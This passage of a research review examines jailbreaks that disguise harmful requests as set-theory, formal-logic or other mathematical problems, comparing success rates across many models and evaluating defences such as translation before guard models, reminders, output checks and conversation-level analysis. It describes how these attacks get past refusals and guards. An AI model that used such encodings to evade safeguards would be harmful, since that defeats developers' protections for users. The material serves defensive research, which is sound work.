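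| Keyword rule, one attempt | 17% | 18% | 72% | 80% |
| Keyword rule, five attempts | 21% | 38% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B, one attempt | 2% | 0% | 62% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B, five attempts | 5% | 7% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 4% | 3% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4, five attempts | 7% | 13% | 75% | 70% |

With five attempts, the jailbreak succeeded about as often on R1 as on V3. The rates were 70% for R1 and 75% for V3 when GPT-4 was the judge, and 85% and 84% when Llama was. Chance could easily produce a difference of five requests in 100, so the lower GPT-4 rate isn't evidence that R1 was safer. The results do count against the idea that a chain of thought is enough to expose a harmful request written in logic. If R1 had regularly recognised the request while working through the formula and then refused, its rates should have been far lower.

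On a single attempt, attacks succeeded more often against R1 than against V3 under the keyword rule, which checks for stock refusal phrases, but less often when GPT-4 judged the answers. R1 may have discussed the formulas without giving harmful instructions, perhaps because it noticed the harmful requests they encoded, or perhaps just because it got sidetracked by the logic. Peng and colleagues report only success rates, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

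The comparison uses the same requests, formulas, surrounding text, judges and number of attempts for both models, and their shared base model rules out differences in pretraining. But DeepSeek then trained the two models differently, in safety as well as reasoning, so the benefits of thinking could have offset a drop in refusals caused by that training. The models also respond differently to at least one attack, TAP, which succeeded far more often on R1 than on V3 in Krishna and colleagues' small test.

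Running R1 on the same formulas with its chain of thought cut short would separate the effect of thinking from the effect of training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) takes 100 AdvBench requests and either states each one outright in a long text or scatters it across fragments that the model has to piece together. To help show where the failure occurs, researchers could replace the fragments with formulas and check whether R1 identifies the harmful request in its chain of thought, and how often it then refuses.

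## Transfer across models and the ability the attack needs

Researchers say that a jailbreak transfers when it works on more than one model, but they use the word for three different results, and not every experiment sends every model the same text. Peng and colleagues sent the same formulas to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which made the two models easy to compare.

Suppose someone writes the wedding request as a set problem and sends the same text to ten models. If most of them return the seating plan, the text transfers. A helper model could instead write a new problem for each target and revise it after every refusal. If that works on most models, the method transfers, even if no single text works on two of them. If the set problem works and the colour game or the logical formulas also work, success transfers between formalisms.

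Anyone can copy a jailbreak text that works on every model, but developers can also collect it and train models to refuse it. If a method produces new text for each target, there is no fixed text to collect. If several formalisms work equally well, a model trained to refuse harmful requests written as set-theory problems may still comply with those written as proofs.

| Attack | Same text for every model? | Text rebuilt for each model? | Several formalisms compared? |
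|---|---|---|---|
| MathPrompt | Yes, 11 models | No | No |
| Encodings by Zhang and colleagues | Yes, eight models | No | Yes, three |
| LogiBreak | Yes, six models | No | No |
| RACE | No | Yes, nine models | Four types of reasoning |

In RACE, each target model wrote the questions used against it. The success rates of 82% on OpenAI o1 and 92% on DeepSeek-R1 therefore show that the method works on both models, but not that the same conversation would work on both. This setup also makes the models harder to compare, because a low rate could mean that a model resisted well or that it wrote poor questions.

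RACE shows that resistance to one attack may not carry over to another. Ying and colleagues found that o1 resisted older attacks much better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did. Most of that advantage disappeared against RACE, which had a success rate of 82% on o1 and 86% on GPT-4.

LogiBreak also worked when a second team retested it on different requests in *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, although it worked far better on some models than on others.

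### One text, many models

GPT-4o wrote each of the 120 MathPrompt problems once, and Bethany and colleagues sent the same set to every target model. With default safety settings, the share of problems that got a harmful answer ranged from 65.8% (79 of 120) for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 87.5% for Claude 3 Haiku.

Size and general ability didn't predict how vulnerable a model was. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o was more vulnerable than an older version of GPT-4 (85.0% against 66.7%), but among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, the small Haiku was more vulnerable than the large Opus (87.5% against 65.8%). Chance explains some of this variation, but probably not all. If all 11 models had the same true rate, their results would typically span about 13 percentage points, but they spanned about 22.

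GPT-4o's rate may also be high because it wrote the problems it was answering, and a model might follow its own phrasing more easily. Using a different helper model to write the problems, while keeping the same requests, targets and judge, would test this.

Average rates also don't show whether the same problems work on every model. If two models each answer 70% of the problems, the share answered by both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. GPT-4o answered 85.0% and Claude 3 Haiku 87.5%, so at least 72.5% of the problems must have worked on both. For Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the minimum is only about 32%. The true overlap is probably larger in both cases, and a table of results for each problem would show it.

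Zhang and colleagues' experiment covers a wider range of models. The first four columns of figures are for HarmBench, and the last gives the lowest and highest rates for the three encodings on JailbreakBench:

| Target model | Set theory | Formal logic | Quantum mechanics | Plain request | JailbreakBench, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.4% | 58.5% | 50.3% | 12.6% | 53–70% |
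| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.6% | 57.2% | 50.9% | 10.7% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4% | 61.6% | 49.7% | 4.4% | 63–78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 16.4% | 61–70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.1% | 60.4% | 44.7% | 4.4% | 46–71% |
| Vicuna 13B | 44.7% | 40.9% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 15–59% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 24.5% | 31.4% | 14.5% | 6.9% | 25–57% |
| GPT-5 | 27.7% | 32.1% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 25–52% |

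Five of the eight models have similar rates, although four different companies made them. Vicuna and the two GPT-5 models have much lower rates, probably for opposite reasons.

### Why GPT-5 resists more

On HarmBench, the three encodings succeeded 24% of the time on average against GPT-5 and 56% against GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training is improving, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash resisted the encodings no better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash on HarmBench and only slightly better on JailbreakBench. GPT-5's greater resistance therefore came from something OpenAI did rather than from a general improvement in newer models.

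One possible explanation is OpenAI's filter, which checks messages to GPT-5 before the model sees them and rejects some that concern biology or weapons of mass destruction. Zhang and colleagues' judge had only two labels, so a blocked message counted as a refusal, and they don't report how many messages the filter blocked.

The filter is unlikely to explain most of the difference. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differ by about 51 of the 159 HarmBench requests, so the filter would have had to block at least that many. HarmBench also covers malware, disinformation and hate speech, which a filter for biology and weapons would mostly let through. The results for GPT-5-Mini are better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues describe the filter as a feature of GPT-5 alone, yet the two models had almost identical average rates (24% and 23% on HarmBench, and 42% for both on JailbreakBench). Unless GPT-5-Mini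 had a similar filter that they didn't mention, the models' own refusals must account for most of the resistance.

Those refusals could have several causes, which the experiment can't separate. The GPT-5 models write a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI had updated its safety training since GPT-4o-mini. MathPrompt had also been public for almost a year when GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI could have trained its models on similar problems.

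Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-5, like Vicuna, failed to engage with the quantum version, and suggest either weak mathematical ability or strong safety training as the cause. Weak mathematical ability is plausible for Vicuna but not for GPT-5, which was by far the stronger model.

GPT-5's resistance depends heavily on the requests. Its average rate was 17 percentage points higher on JailbreakBench than on HarmBench, and its rate for set theory nearly doubled, from 27.7% to 52.0%. The average for the four older models that also received surface notation rose by only about 8 points. GPT-5-Mini's average rose by 19 points, so the filter probably isn't the cause here either. The GPT-5 models may be better trained to refuse some kinds of harmful requests than others, but Zhang and colleagues don't break down the results by category.

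A repeat of the experiment could also give somewhat different figures. Zhang and colleagues used a setting that removed most of the randomness from the other models' answers, but the GPT-5 models, including the judge, GPT-5-Nano, don't accept it. The researchers also tried each request only once.

No published test of recast requests seems to cover the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models that were in use in late 2026. The newest results come from *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, which tested models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash between February and May 2026. Explicit reasoning was switched off wherever possible, so the results may not reflect normal use. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful help with 49.5% of the logic requests, which broadly agrees with the 58.5% that Zhang and colleagues found on HarmBench. Opus 4.5 did so with only 6.7%, largely because many of its outputs were blocked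 or empty. Results vary too widely among models released within a few months of each other to predict how their successors would respond.

### From one formalism to another

Across all eight models, set theory and formal logic had nearly the same average success rate on HarmBench, at 50.7% and 50.1%. On JailbreakBench the rates were 63.4% and 60.9%. The attack's success therefore doesn't depend on set theory in particular. Quantum mechanics had lower rates, at 38.0% on HarmBench and 43.5% on JailbreakBench, but still did far better than plain requests.

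Zhang and colleagues argue that formal logic has an advantage on newer models. Across the two GPT-5 models and both test sets, formal logic averaged 42.1%, compared with 37.1% for set theory. They suggest that models learn to recognise harmful sets more easily than harmful intent spread over the steps of a proof.

Nearly all of logic's advantage over set theory comes from GPT-5-Mini. Across the two test sets, which total 259 requests for each model, logic succeeded with 107 requests on GPT-5-Mini and set theory with 83. On GPT-5 the totals were 99 and 96, and set theory did better on JailbreakBench. A real weakness to proofs should have appeared in both models, unless OpenAI had trained them very differently.

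On GPT-4o-mini, set theory succeeded with 60.4% of the HarmBench requests and logic with 58.5%, but these averages don't show whether the two formalisms succeeded on the same requests. If they did, trying both would add almost nothing. If success with one were unrelated to success with the other, at least one would work on about 84% of requests. Developers would need to know which case is closer to the truth. A large overlap would mean that the weakness lies mainly in certain topics, and better refusals on those topics could help against both formalisms. If the successes were unrelated, each formalism would need separate attention.

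### The ability the attack needs

The encodings worked less well on Vicuna 13B than on five models with better safety training, even though Vicuna answered more plain HarmBench requests than any other model in the experiment. Vicuna's makers fine-tuned it from Llama 2 on conversations that users had shared, without any explicit safety training. The quantum version succeeded on Vicuna 21.4% of the time, slightly less often than the plain request.

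Zhang and colleagues think that Vicuna couldn't follow the mathematics. A model that can't solve the recast problem can't give the harmful answer, so even a model with weak refusals can have a low attack success rate. Llama 3 8B has fewer parameters than Vicuna but had much higher attack success rates, so size isn't the limit. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well either model solves harmless problems in the same notation, which would have tested their explanation directly.

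Peng and colleagues saw something similar when they sent LogiBreak's formulas in other languages. In Chinese and Japanese, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B often failed to understand complicated formulas and gave answers that missed the point, without refusing. These are the success rates after five attempts:

| Language and judge | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
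|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Llama 3 70B | 48% | 48% | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| Chinese, GPT-4 | 69% | 88% | 93% | 96% | 93% |
| Japanese, Llama 3 70B | 91% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Japanese, GPT-4 | 39% | 37% | 58% | 65% | 66% |

The size of the gap depends on the judge, but the two small models have the lowest rates in every row. In Dutch they did about as well as the others. The keyword judge did not detect the problem at all. It gave Llama 3 8B a rate of 100% in Chinese, because an answer based on a misunderstood formula contains no refusal.

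A simple formula separates the two things that decide whether an attack works:

attack success rate ≈ share of requests the model works out × share of those it then helps with

The share of problems a model can work out limits how often the attack can succeed. If a model can work out only 40% of them, the attack can't succeed more than about 40% of the time, even if the model never refuses. If its next version can work out 90% and is equally willing to help, the success rate will more than double. Better mathematical ability can therefore make a model more vulnerable without any change in its safety training. In GPT-5, willingness to help seems to have fallen by enough to outweigh this effect.

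An attack's success rate may be low because the model withholds harmful help or because it doesn't understand the requests. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, GPT-4o gave harmful help with 3 of 105 requests in the constructed language Toki Pona and 3 of 105 in a Caesar cipher, but it had worked out only 16 of the Toki Pona requests, compared with 101 of the ciphers. Assuming it understood every request it helped with, it helped with about 19% of the requests it understood in Toki Pona and 3% of those in the cipher. The 19% is very uncertain because it rests on only 16 requests. But two human readers also found that GPT-4o rarely understood the Toki Pona, so the low success rate there is poor evidence of safety.

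The researchers then rewrote the Toki Pona requests in English at three levels of clarity. Each of the six models worked out a larger share of the requests at the clearest level than at the vaguest, by 15 to 41 percentage points. The models showed no common pattern in how much harmful help they gave as the requests became clearer. A model has to understand a request for this kind of attack to work, but understanding it doesn't determine how the model responds.

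*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* found the same limit in its cipher experiments. Layering several ciphers raised the attack's success only on GPT-4o, the one model that could still decode many of the messages.

Low scores for encoded requests in the MLCommons test are hard to interpret for the same reason. Maple and colleagues add that the judge may be unable to read an encoded reply, and that the same attack could look stronger on one class of models than on another because they differ in decoding ability. If so, a low score on a small model would be weak evidence about a large one.

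### What the answers are worth

A model's answer to the recast problem may satisfy a judge and still be wrong, which makes it of little use to an attacker who needs working instructions. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names this loss of quality and provides a way to measure it.

Judging whether a harmful answer is correct takes expertise, and researchers rarely have an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both difficulties by using questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and making models refuse them. They sometimes gave the model an instruction to refuse and sometimes fine-tuned it on refusals. They also had GPT-4o reword arithmetic questions to sound dangerous while keeping the numbers the same, so that a model's existing safety training would reject them. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the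 answers:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ normal accuracy

The second accuracy counts only questions that the model answered. Suppose a model normally gets 90 of 100 questions right. After a jailbreak, it answers 80 of them and gets 36 right, an accuracy of 45%. The attack success rate is 80%, and the tax is 50% because accuracy fell by half.

The tax, meaning the share of its accuracy a model loses under an attack, varied greatly between attacks. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 91%, from about 94% to about 8%. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little. Some attacks didn't lower it at all, so refusal training hadn't damaged the underlying ability. Attacks with high success rates didn't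 necessarily have a low tax.

Unfamiliar wording can make a question harder even without a jailbreak, which is especially relevant to recast requests. To control for this in their reworded arithmetic questions, Nikolić and colleagues wrote a second version about harmless oddities such as unicorns. They kept a dangerous-sounding question only if the model answered its harmless version correctly. On these questions, PAIR and a related attack got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

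The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, didn't shrink with model size and stayed high for most attacks on the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Harder questions didn't consistently raise it either. PAIR reduced accuracy more on school math problems than on competition problems.

### The tax on more capable models

A year later, researchers at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests, four of them in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

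The comparison between these two models mixes capability with thinking time, because Opus 4.6 was the only model the researchers also tested with extended thinking. But the loss generally shrank across the range of Claude models, so thinking time can't fully explain the difference. Much of it came from decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not. In a check of three models, better decoding went with more accurate answers, with a correlation of 0.79.

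The jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on tests that needed more reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning each test required, the researchers compared the models' normal accuracy with and without a chance to reason first. Reasoning added 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and only 1 point on a biology test that mostly requires recall. On average, the jailbreaks removed 21.8% of normal accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology test. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because they used only five tests, which also differ in length and subject. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training.

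The two studies may disagree because they tested different attacks. PAIR uses a helper model to reword the question, and a better target model can't recover a detail that the helper dropped or changed. All 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study used fixed templates or ciphers that needed no language model to construct, and a better model can decode a difficult cipher and recover the whole question. In one version of PAIR, Nikolić and colleagues told the helper to leave the question itself alone, which should have limited such errors, though helpers don't always follow instructions. The studies also count refusals differently, as Nikolić and colleagues left them out while the Anthropic researchers measured accuracy over every question.

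Neither study tested requests recast as mathematics or logic, so applying the results to such requests is an inference, and the two sets of results support different conclusions. Recast requests resemble ciphers because the model must work through unfamiliar notation, which newer models do better. They resemble PAIR because they rely on a helper model that may lose part of the request. They also require reasoning by design and make the message longer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, jailbreaks that added more text generally caused larger losses in capability, including those that didn't use ciphers.

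The wedding request would make a good test. Researchers could train a model to refuse seating plans, send it a hundred requests for them written as set problems, and count how many answers keep every feuding pair apart. The baseline would be the model's accuracy on the plain requests before that training. Researchers could also send the same set problems to the original model to measure how much of the drop in accuracy came from the notation alone.

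Even a large tax would offer little protection when the attacker can check the answer and ask again, as with a seating plan.

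## Defences that recover the request behind the problem

Translating a recast request back into plain language before a safety check should help if the model answers because its refusal training didn't cover requests in that form. It could also help if the model detects the harm but answers anyway, as long as a separate model, called a guard, does the check. A guard only labels messages as safe or unsafe, so the tendency to finish the problem doesn't affect it. Translation should add little against games and pseudo-equations, where the request is already readable.

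### Inverse semantic mapping

Zhang and colleagues proposed this defence after testing their six mathematical encodings, and named it inverse semantic mapping. They treat the attacker's rewriting as a function E that turns a request x into a problem E(x). The defender trains a decoder D to undo it, so that D(E(x)) is close to x. For the wedding dinner, where the developer has forbidden seating plans, the defence could work as follows:

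1. The set problem arrives with a note explaining which letter stands for which relative.
2. A translator model restates it as a request to seat six relatives at two tables so that no feuding pair sits together. It must not solve the problem, or it would produce the seating plan itself.
3. A guard reads the restatement and blocks it as a request for a seating plan.
4. If the guard finds nothing wrong, the target model receives the original problem and solves it.

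Without the note, the translator could only describe splitting six items into two groups, and the guard should let that through.

Zhang and colleagues didn't build the defence, and they list its feasibility and cost as open questions. They also suggest flagging messages with an unusually high density of mathematical symbols, but this would flag many harmless messages too, such as maths homework.

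*DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a similar defence against ciphers and foreign languages. The defence detects and decodes Base64, for example, then passes the result to Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. Software can decode Base64 exactly, but no fixed rule turns a set-theory problem written by a helper model back into the original request, so the translator has to interpret the problem and may get it wrong.

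### The closest test

The same three researchers and nine others published the closest test, *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026). They put a translator in front of five guards protecting two vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They then sent 100 HarmBench requests through 11 attacks. Five attacks used text (set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and CodeAttack), and the other six put the request in an image.

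The target model acted as its own translator, transcribing any image and restating the request for the guard. These are the success rates of the two mathematical attacks on one of the targets, Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

| Guard | Set theory, guard alone | Set theory, with translation | Logic, guard alone | Logic, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 12% | 1% | 14% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 17% | 4% | 15% | 1% |
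| GuardReasoner-VL | 43% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| ThinkGuard | 42% | 19% | 21% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 29% | 18% | 19% |

With no guard, attacks written in set theory succeeded 47% of the time and those written in logic 26%. Across all ten pairings of guard and target, translation reduced the average success rate from 32% to 14% for set theory and from 24% to 12% for logic. These results support the prediction, although the benefit varied widely between guards.

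### Weak guards and unreadable requests

The "blind" in the paper's title refers to images. WildGuard reads only text, and on its own it blocked none of the requests in five of the six image formats. When given transcribed and restated versions of the requests, it blocked 67% to 80% of them in four of those formats and 29% in the fifth.

Mathematics is different because the guard receives every symbol. WildGuard alone cut the success rate of set-theory attacks from 47% to 12%, so it must have detected many of the requests in mathematical form. GuardReasoner-VL did little on its own but stopped nearly all of them after translation into plain language, which suggests that it interpreted the mathematics poorly. Llama Guard 3 gained almost nothing from translation. The same target model wrote the translations for all five guards, so the gap in attack success after translation, 1% with WildGuard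 and 29% with Llama Guard 3, probably reflects how strictly each guard classifies plain language.

A strict guard can block a harmful request even when the translation is poor. A judge found that Qwen2.5-VL's translations kept the specific original request in only 44% of cases for set theory and 18% for logic, yet WildGuard blocked 92% and 83% of the translations. Many translations probably kept the topic but lost the details, and the topic was enough for WildGuard to block them. Some details may also have been lost earlier, when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the mathematical versions.

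A much larger translator didn't improve the defence against mathematical attacks. With GuardReasoner-VL as the guard, replacing the 7-billion-parameter translator with Llama 3.3 70B raised the success rate of set theory attacks from 6% to 12% and of logic attacks from 5% to 9%. Each difference amounts to only a few requests, but neither suggests that the small translator was limiting the defence.

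### The cost to harmless requests

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested a stricter version with re-screening, in which the guard checks both the restatement and the text before translation, and blocks the request if it flags either. They counted a request as broken if any of the 11 attacks worked on it. This combined rate was typically about four times the average rate for a single attack. For example, if two attacks each break 20 of 100 requests with no overlap, the average is 20% and the combined rate is 40%.

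For harmless requests they used OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe requests that resemble harmful ones. With no guard, the attacks together broke 89% of the harmful requests on Qwen2.5-VL, and the model refused 25.8% of the harmless ones. The guards changed both figures:

| Guard | Combined attack success: guard alone | With translation | With re-screening | Harmless requests refused: guard alone | With translation | With re-screening |
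|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48.2% | 62.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49.3% | 62.0% | 83.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65.2% | 59.2% | 84.7% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44.3% | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29.0% | 33.2% | 35.5% |

Translation looks much less useful here than it did for mathematics, mainly because of CodeAttack. Restating code in prose can remove what a guard would have flagged, and CodeAttack's average success rate across the ten pairings rose from 36% to 52% with translation. When all 11 attacks were included, translation produced no statistically significant improvement in any pairing after correction for multiple tests, but it produced a significant improvement in nine of the ten when CodeAttack was excluded.

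In every pairing, re-screening lowered combined attack success but raised refusals of harmless requests. None of the 30 configurations brought combined attack success down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless requests. Re-screening added little against the mathematical attacks, reducing average success from 14% to 13% for set theory and from 12% to 10% for logic. A developer concerned mainly with these attacks could skip re-screening and avoid most of the extra refusals.

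The guards account for many of the refusals of harmless text requests. With WildGuard alone, the system refused 79% of these requests. Adding translation lowered this to 68%, perhaps because the restatements used milder wording. Both rates would be far too high for a public service, but everyday messages would trigger fewer refusals than a test set chosen to look dangerous.

To check that they hadn't tuned the defence to its own test, the researchers repeated the experiment on 100 HarmBench requests they had not used during development. None of the 32 comparisons between the two sets showed a significant difference after correction. The researchers had no such check for new kinds of mathematics, so it is unknown how well the translator would handle an unfamiliar formalism. Its instructions mentioned set theory and formal logic as possible encodings, and the four attacks added after those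 instructions were finalised all used images.

### Guards and reminders without translation

Peng and colleagues gave their logical formulas directly to Llama Guard 3, which classified about 36% of them as safe. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the same guard blocked 94% of plain HarmBench requests. The two sets of requests differ, but the gap suggests that rewriting requests as logic gets some of them past the guard. Peng and colleagues don't report how many harmless formulas the guard would have blocked.

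They also tried a self-reminder, an added instruction that tells the model to answer responsibly. These are the success rates with five attempts per request:

| Target model | Keyword rule, no defence | Keyword rule, reminder | GPT-4, no defence | GPT-4, reminder | GPT-4, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 17% | 48% | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 81% | 62% | 44% | 23% |
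| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 90% | 75% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82% | 76% | 66% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 74% | 63% | 26% | 27% |

Judged by the keyword rule, the reminder worked well only on Llama 3 8B. Peng and colleagues draw the same conclusion from GPT-4's labels, but by those labels the attack success rate also fell sharply on DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT models. DeepSeek-V3 apparently gave much less harmful content but kept answering without a stock refusal phrase. Llama 3 8B still had by far the lowest attack success rate, and Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest.

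A reminder was also the best of four defences that Ying and colleagues tested against RACE, their multi-turn attack. They report that it lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 17.6 percentage points. RACE still succeeded 71.0% of the time on the AdvBench subset, down from 91.3%, and 50.5% of the time on HarmBench, down from 66.7%. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt lowered the success rate by only 3.8 points on average. SmoothLLM and JailGuard, which alter the message and compare the model's responses, lowered it by at most 13 and 16.5 points respectively.

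All four defences were designed for single messages. Changing a few characters can break an attack that depends on an exact string, but RACE uses ordinary sentences, which keep their meaning after such changes.

### Checking the answer

A guard that checks the answer often gets plain language, even when the request was full of symbols, because MathPrompt and LogiBreak both prompt the target to make its solution concrete. Someone who asks for a bread recipe, for example, needs the ingredients, times and temperatures in words. Guards handle plain language best, so checking the answer helps whatever formalism the request used. The advantage is smaller when the answer can stay abstract. The couple at the wedding, for instance, could use two lists of initials, which a guard could not interpret.

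Researchers already use the HarmBench classifier to check answers when they measure attack success. Checking answers in a live service is harder, because the classifier also receives the original harmful request, while a guard would receive only the recast version.

*Obscure but Effective* (2026), which tests attacks in classical Chinese, offers more direct evidence. Adding a translation step before the output filter reduced attack success on DeepSeek's reasoning model from 36% to 26%.

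*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) describes another defence, which compares the request with the answer to work out what the user wanted. It reports strong protection with few refusals of harmless requests. This could suit recast requests well, since a recipe in the answer would show what an abstract problem was for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked only the input, so their results don't show how much checking the answer would add to translation.

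### Checking the whole conversation

A guard has to read all three messages together to catch a seating request spread across them. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) includes an intent analyser that uses the full conversation history to decide whether to refuse.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained the target model to make this assessment itself. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, such as a task split into harmless-looking parts. It then scores a harmless and a harmful interpretation of the user's aim, rates the overall risk from 1 to 5, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. Considering both interpretations should make the model less likely to refuse just because a topic is sensitive.

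The training data included 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on annotated examples and then used reinforcement learning. They tested it with seven multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful requests that they had kept out of training:

| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered fully |
|---|---|---|
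| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted for conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Reminder, adapted for conversations | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| STAIR, trained to reason about safety | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE greatly reduced attack success without making the model refuse more harmless requests. It also lowered average attack success on Qwen3 8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. The training data included conversations from five of the seven attack methods, but the other two also succeeded less often against the Llama model after training, falling from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%.

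The model flagged signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh, but in almost none of the harmless conversations at any turn. This increase also suggests that the model used the conversation history. The assessment adds about 250 tokens to each turn of an ordinary conversation.

RACE wasn't among the seven attacks, so it is unclear how well TRACE would detect a plan disguised as a series of reasoning tasks. The over-refusal tests also used single prompts and don't measure how often the model would refuse late in a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject.

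*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* describes a general-purpose model that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, already uses to protect public-service chatbots. The model reads the whole conversation, sets aside any academic, fictional or code-based framing, and judges the underlying request. On 159 attacks and 770 harmless messages from real chatbots, the deployed version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, caught 86.8% of the attacks, and 82.1% of the messages it flagged were attacks. Each check took about 1.5 seconds. A specialised guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 73.6% of the attacks.

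### Letting real mathematics through

GovTech's figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 30 of the 770 harmless messages, or 3.9%. Attacks made up 17% of the test. If only one message in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rate would produce about 39 false alarms for each attack, and a service that refused every flagged message would mostly turn away ordinary users.

Some defences are designed to err towards refusal. *SAID* (2025) describes one that extracts the main aims from a message, tests each separately and rejects the message if any seems unsafe. The rationale is that missing an attack is worse than refusing too cautiously. That may be sensible for a chatbot with a narrow purpose, but the same rule could make a mathematics tutor or planning assistant hard to use.

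Unusual formatting can also make a guard more likely to flag harmless requests. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues put such requests into CodeAttack's template, the share that Llama Guard 3 flagged rose from 10% to 61%. It is unclear whether set theory or logic has a similar effect. Training with TRACE had little effect on ordinary mathematics, as the Llama model scored 79.6% on a set of school problems, compared with 81.1% before training. Those problems don't resemble recast requests, though, so the score is weak evidence about whether the model mistakenly refuses harmless proofs or plans.

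Measuring the harm gap on problems written in the same notation would test this directly. A guard set to block seating plans should block the wedding problem when the letters stand for relatives and allow the same problem when they stand for computer programs.
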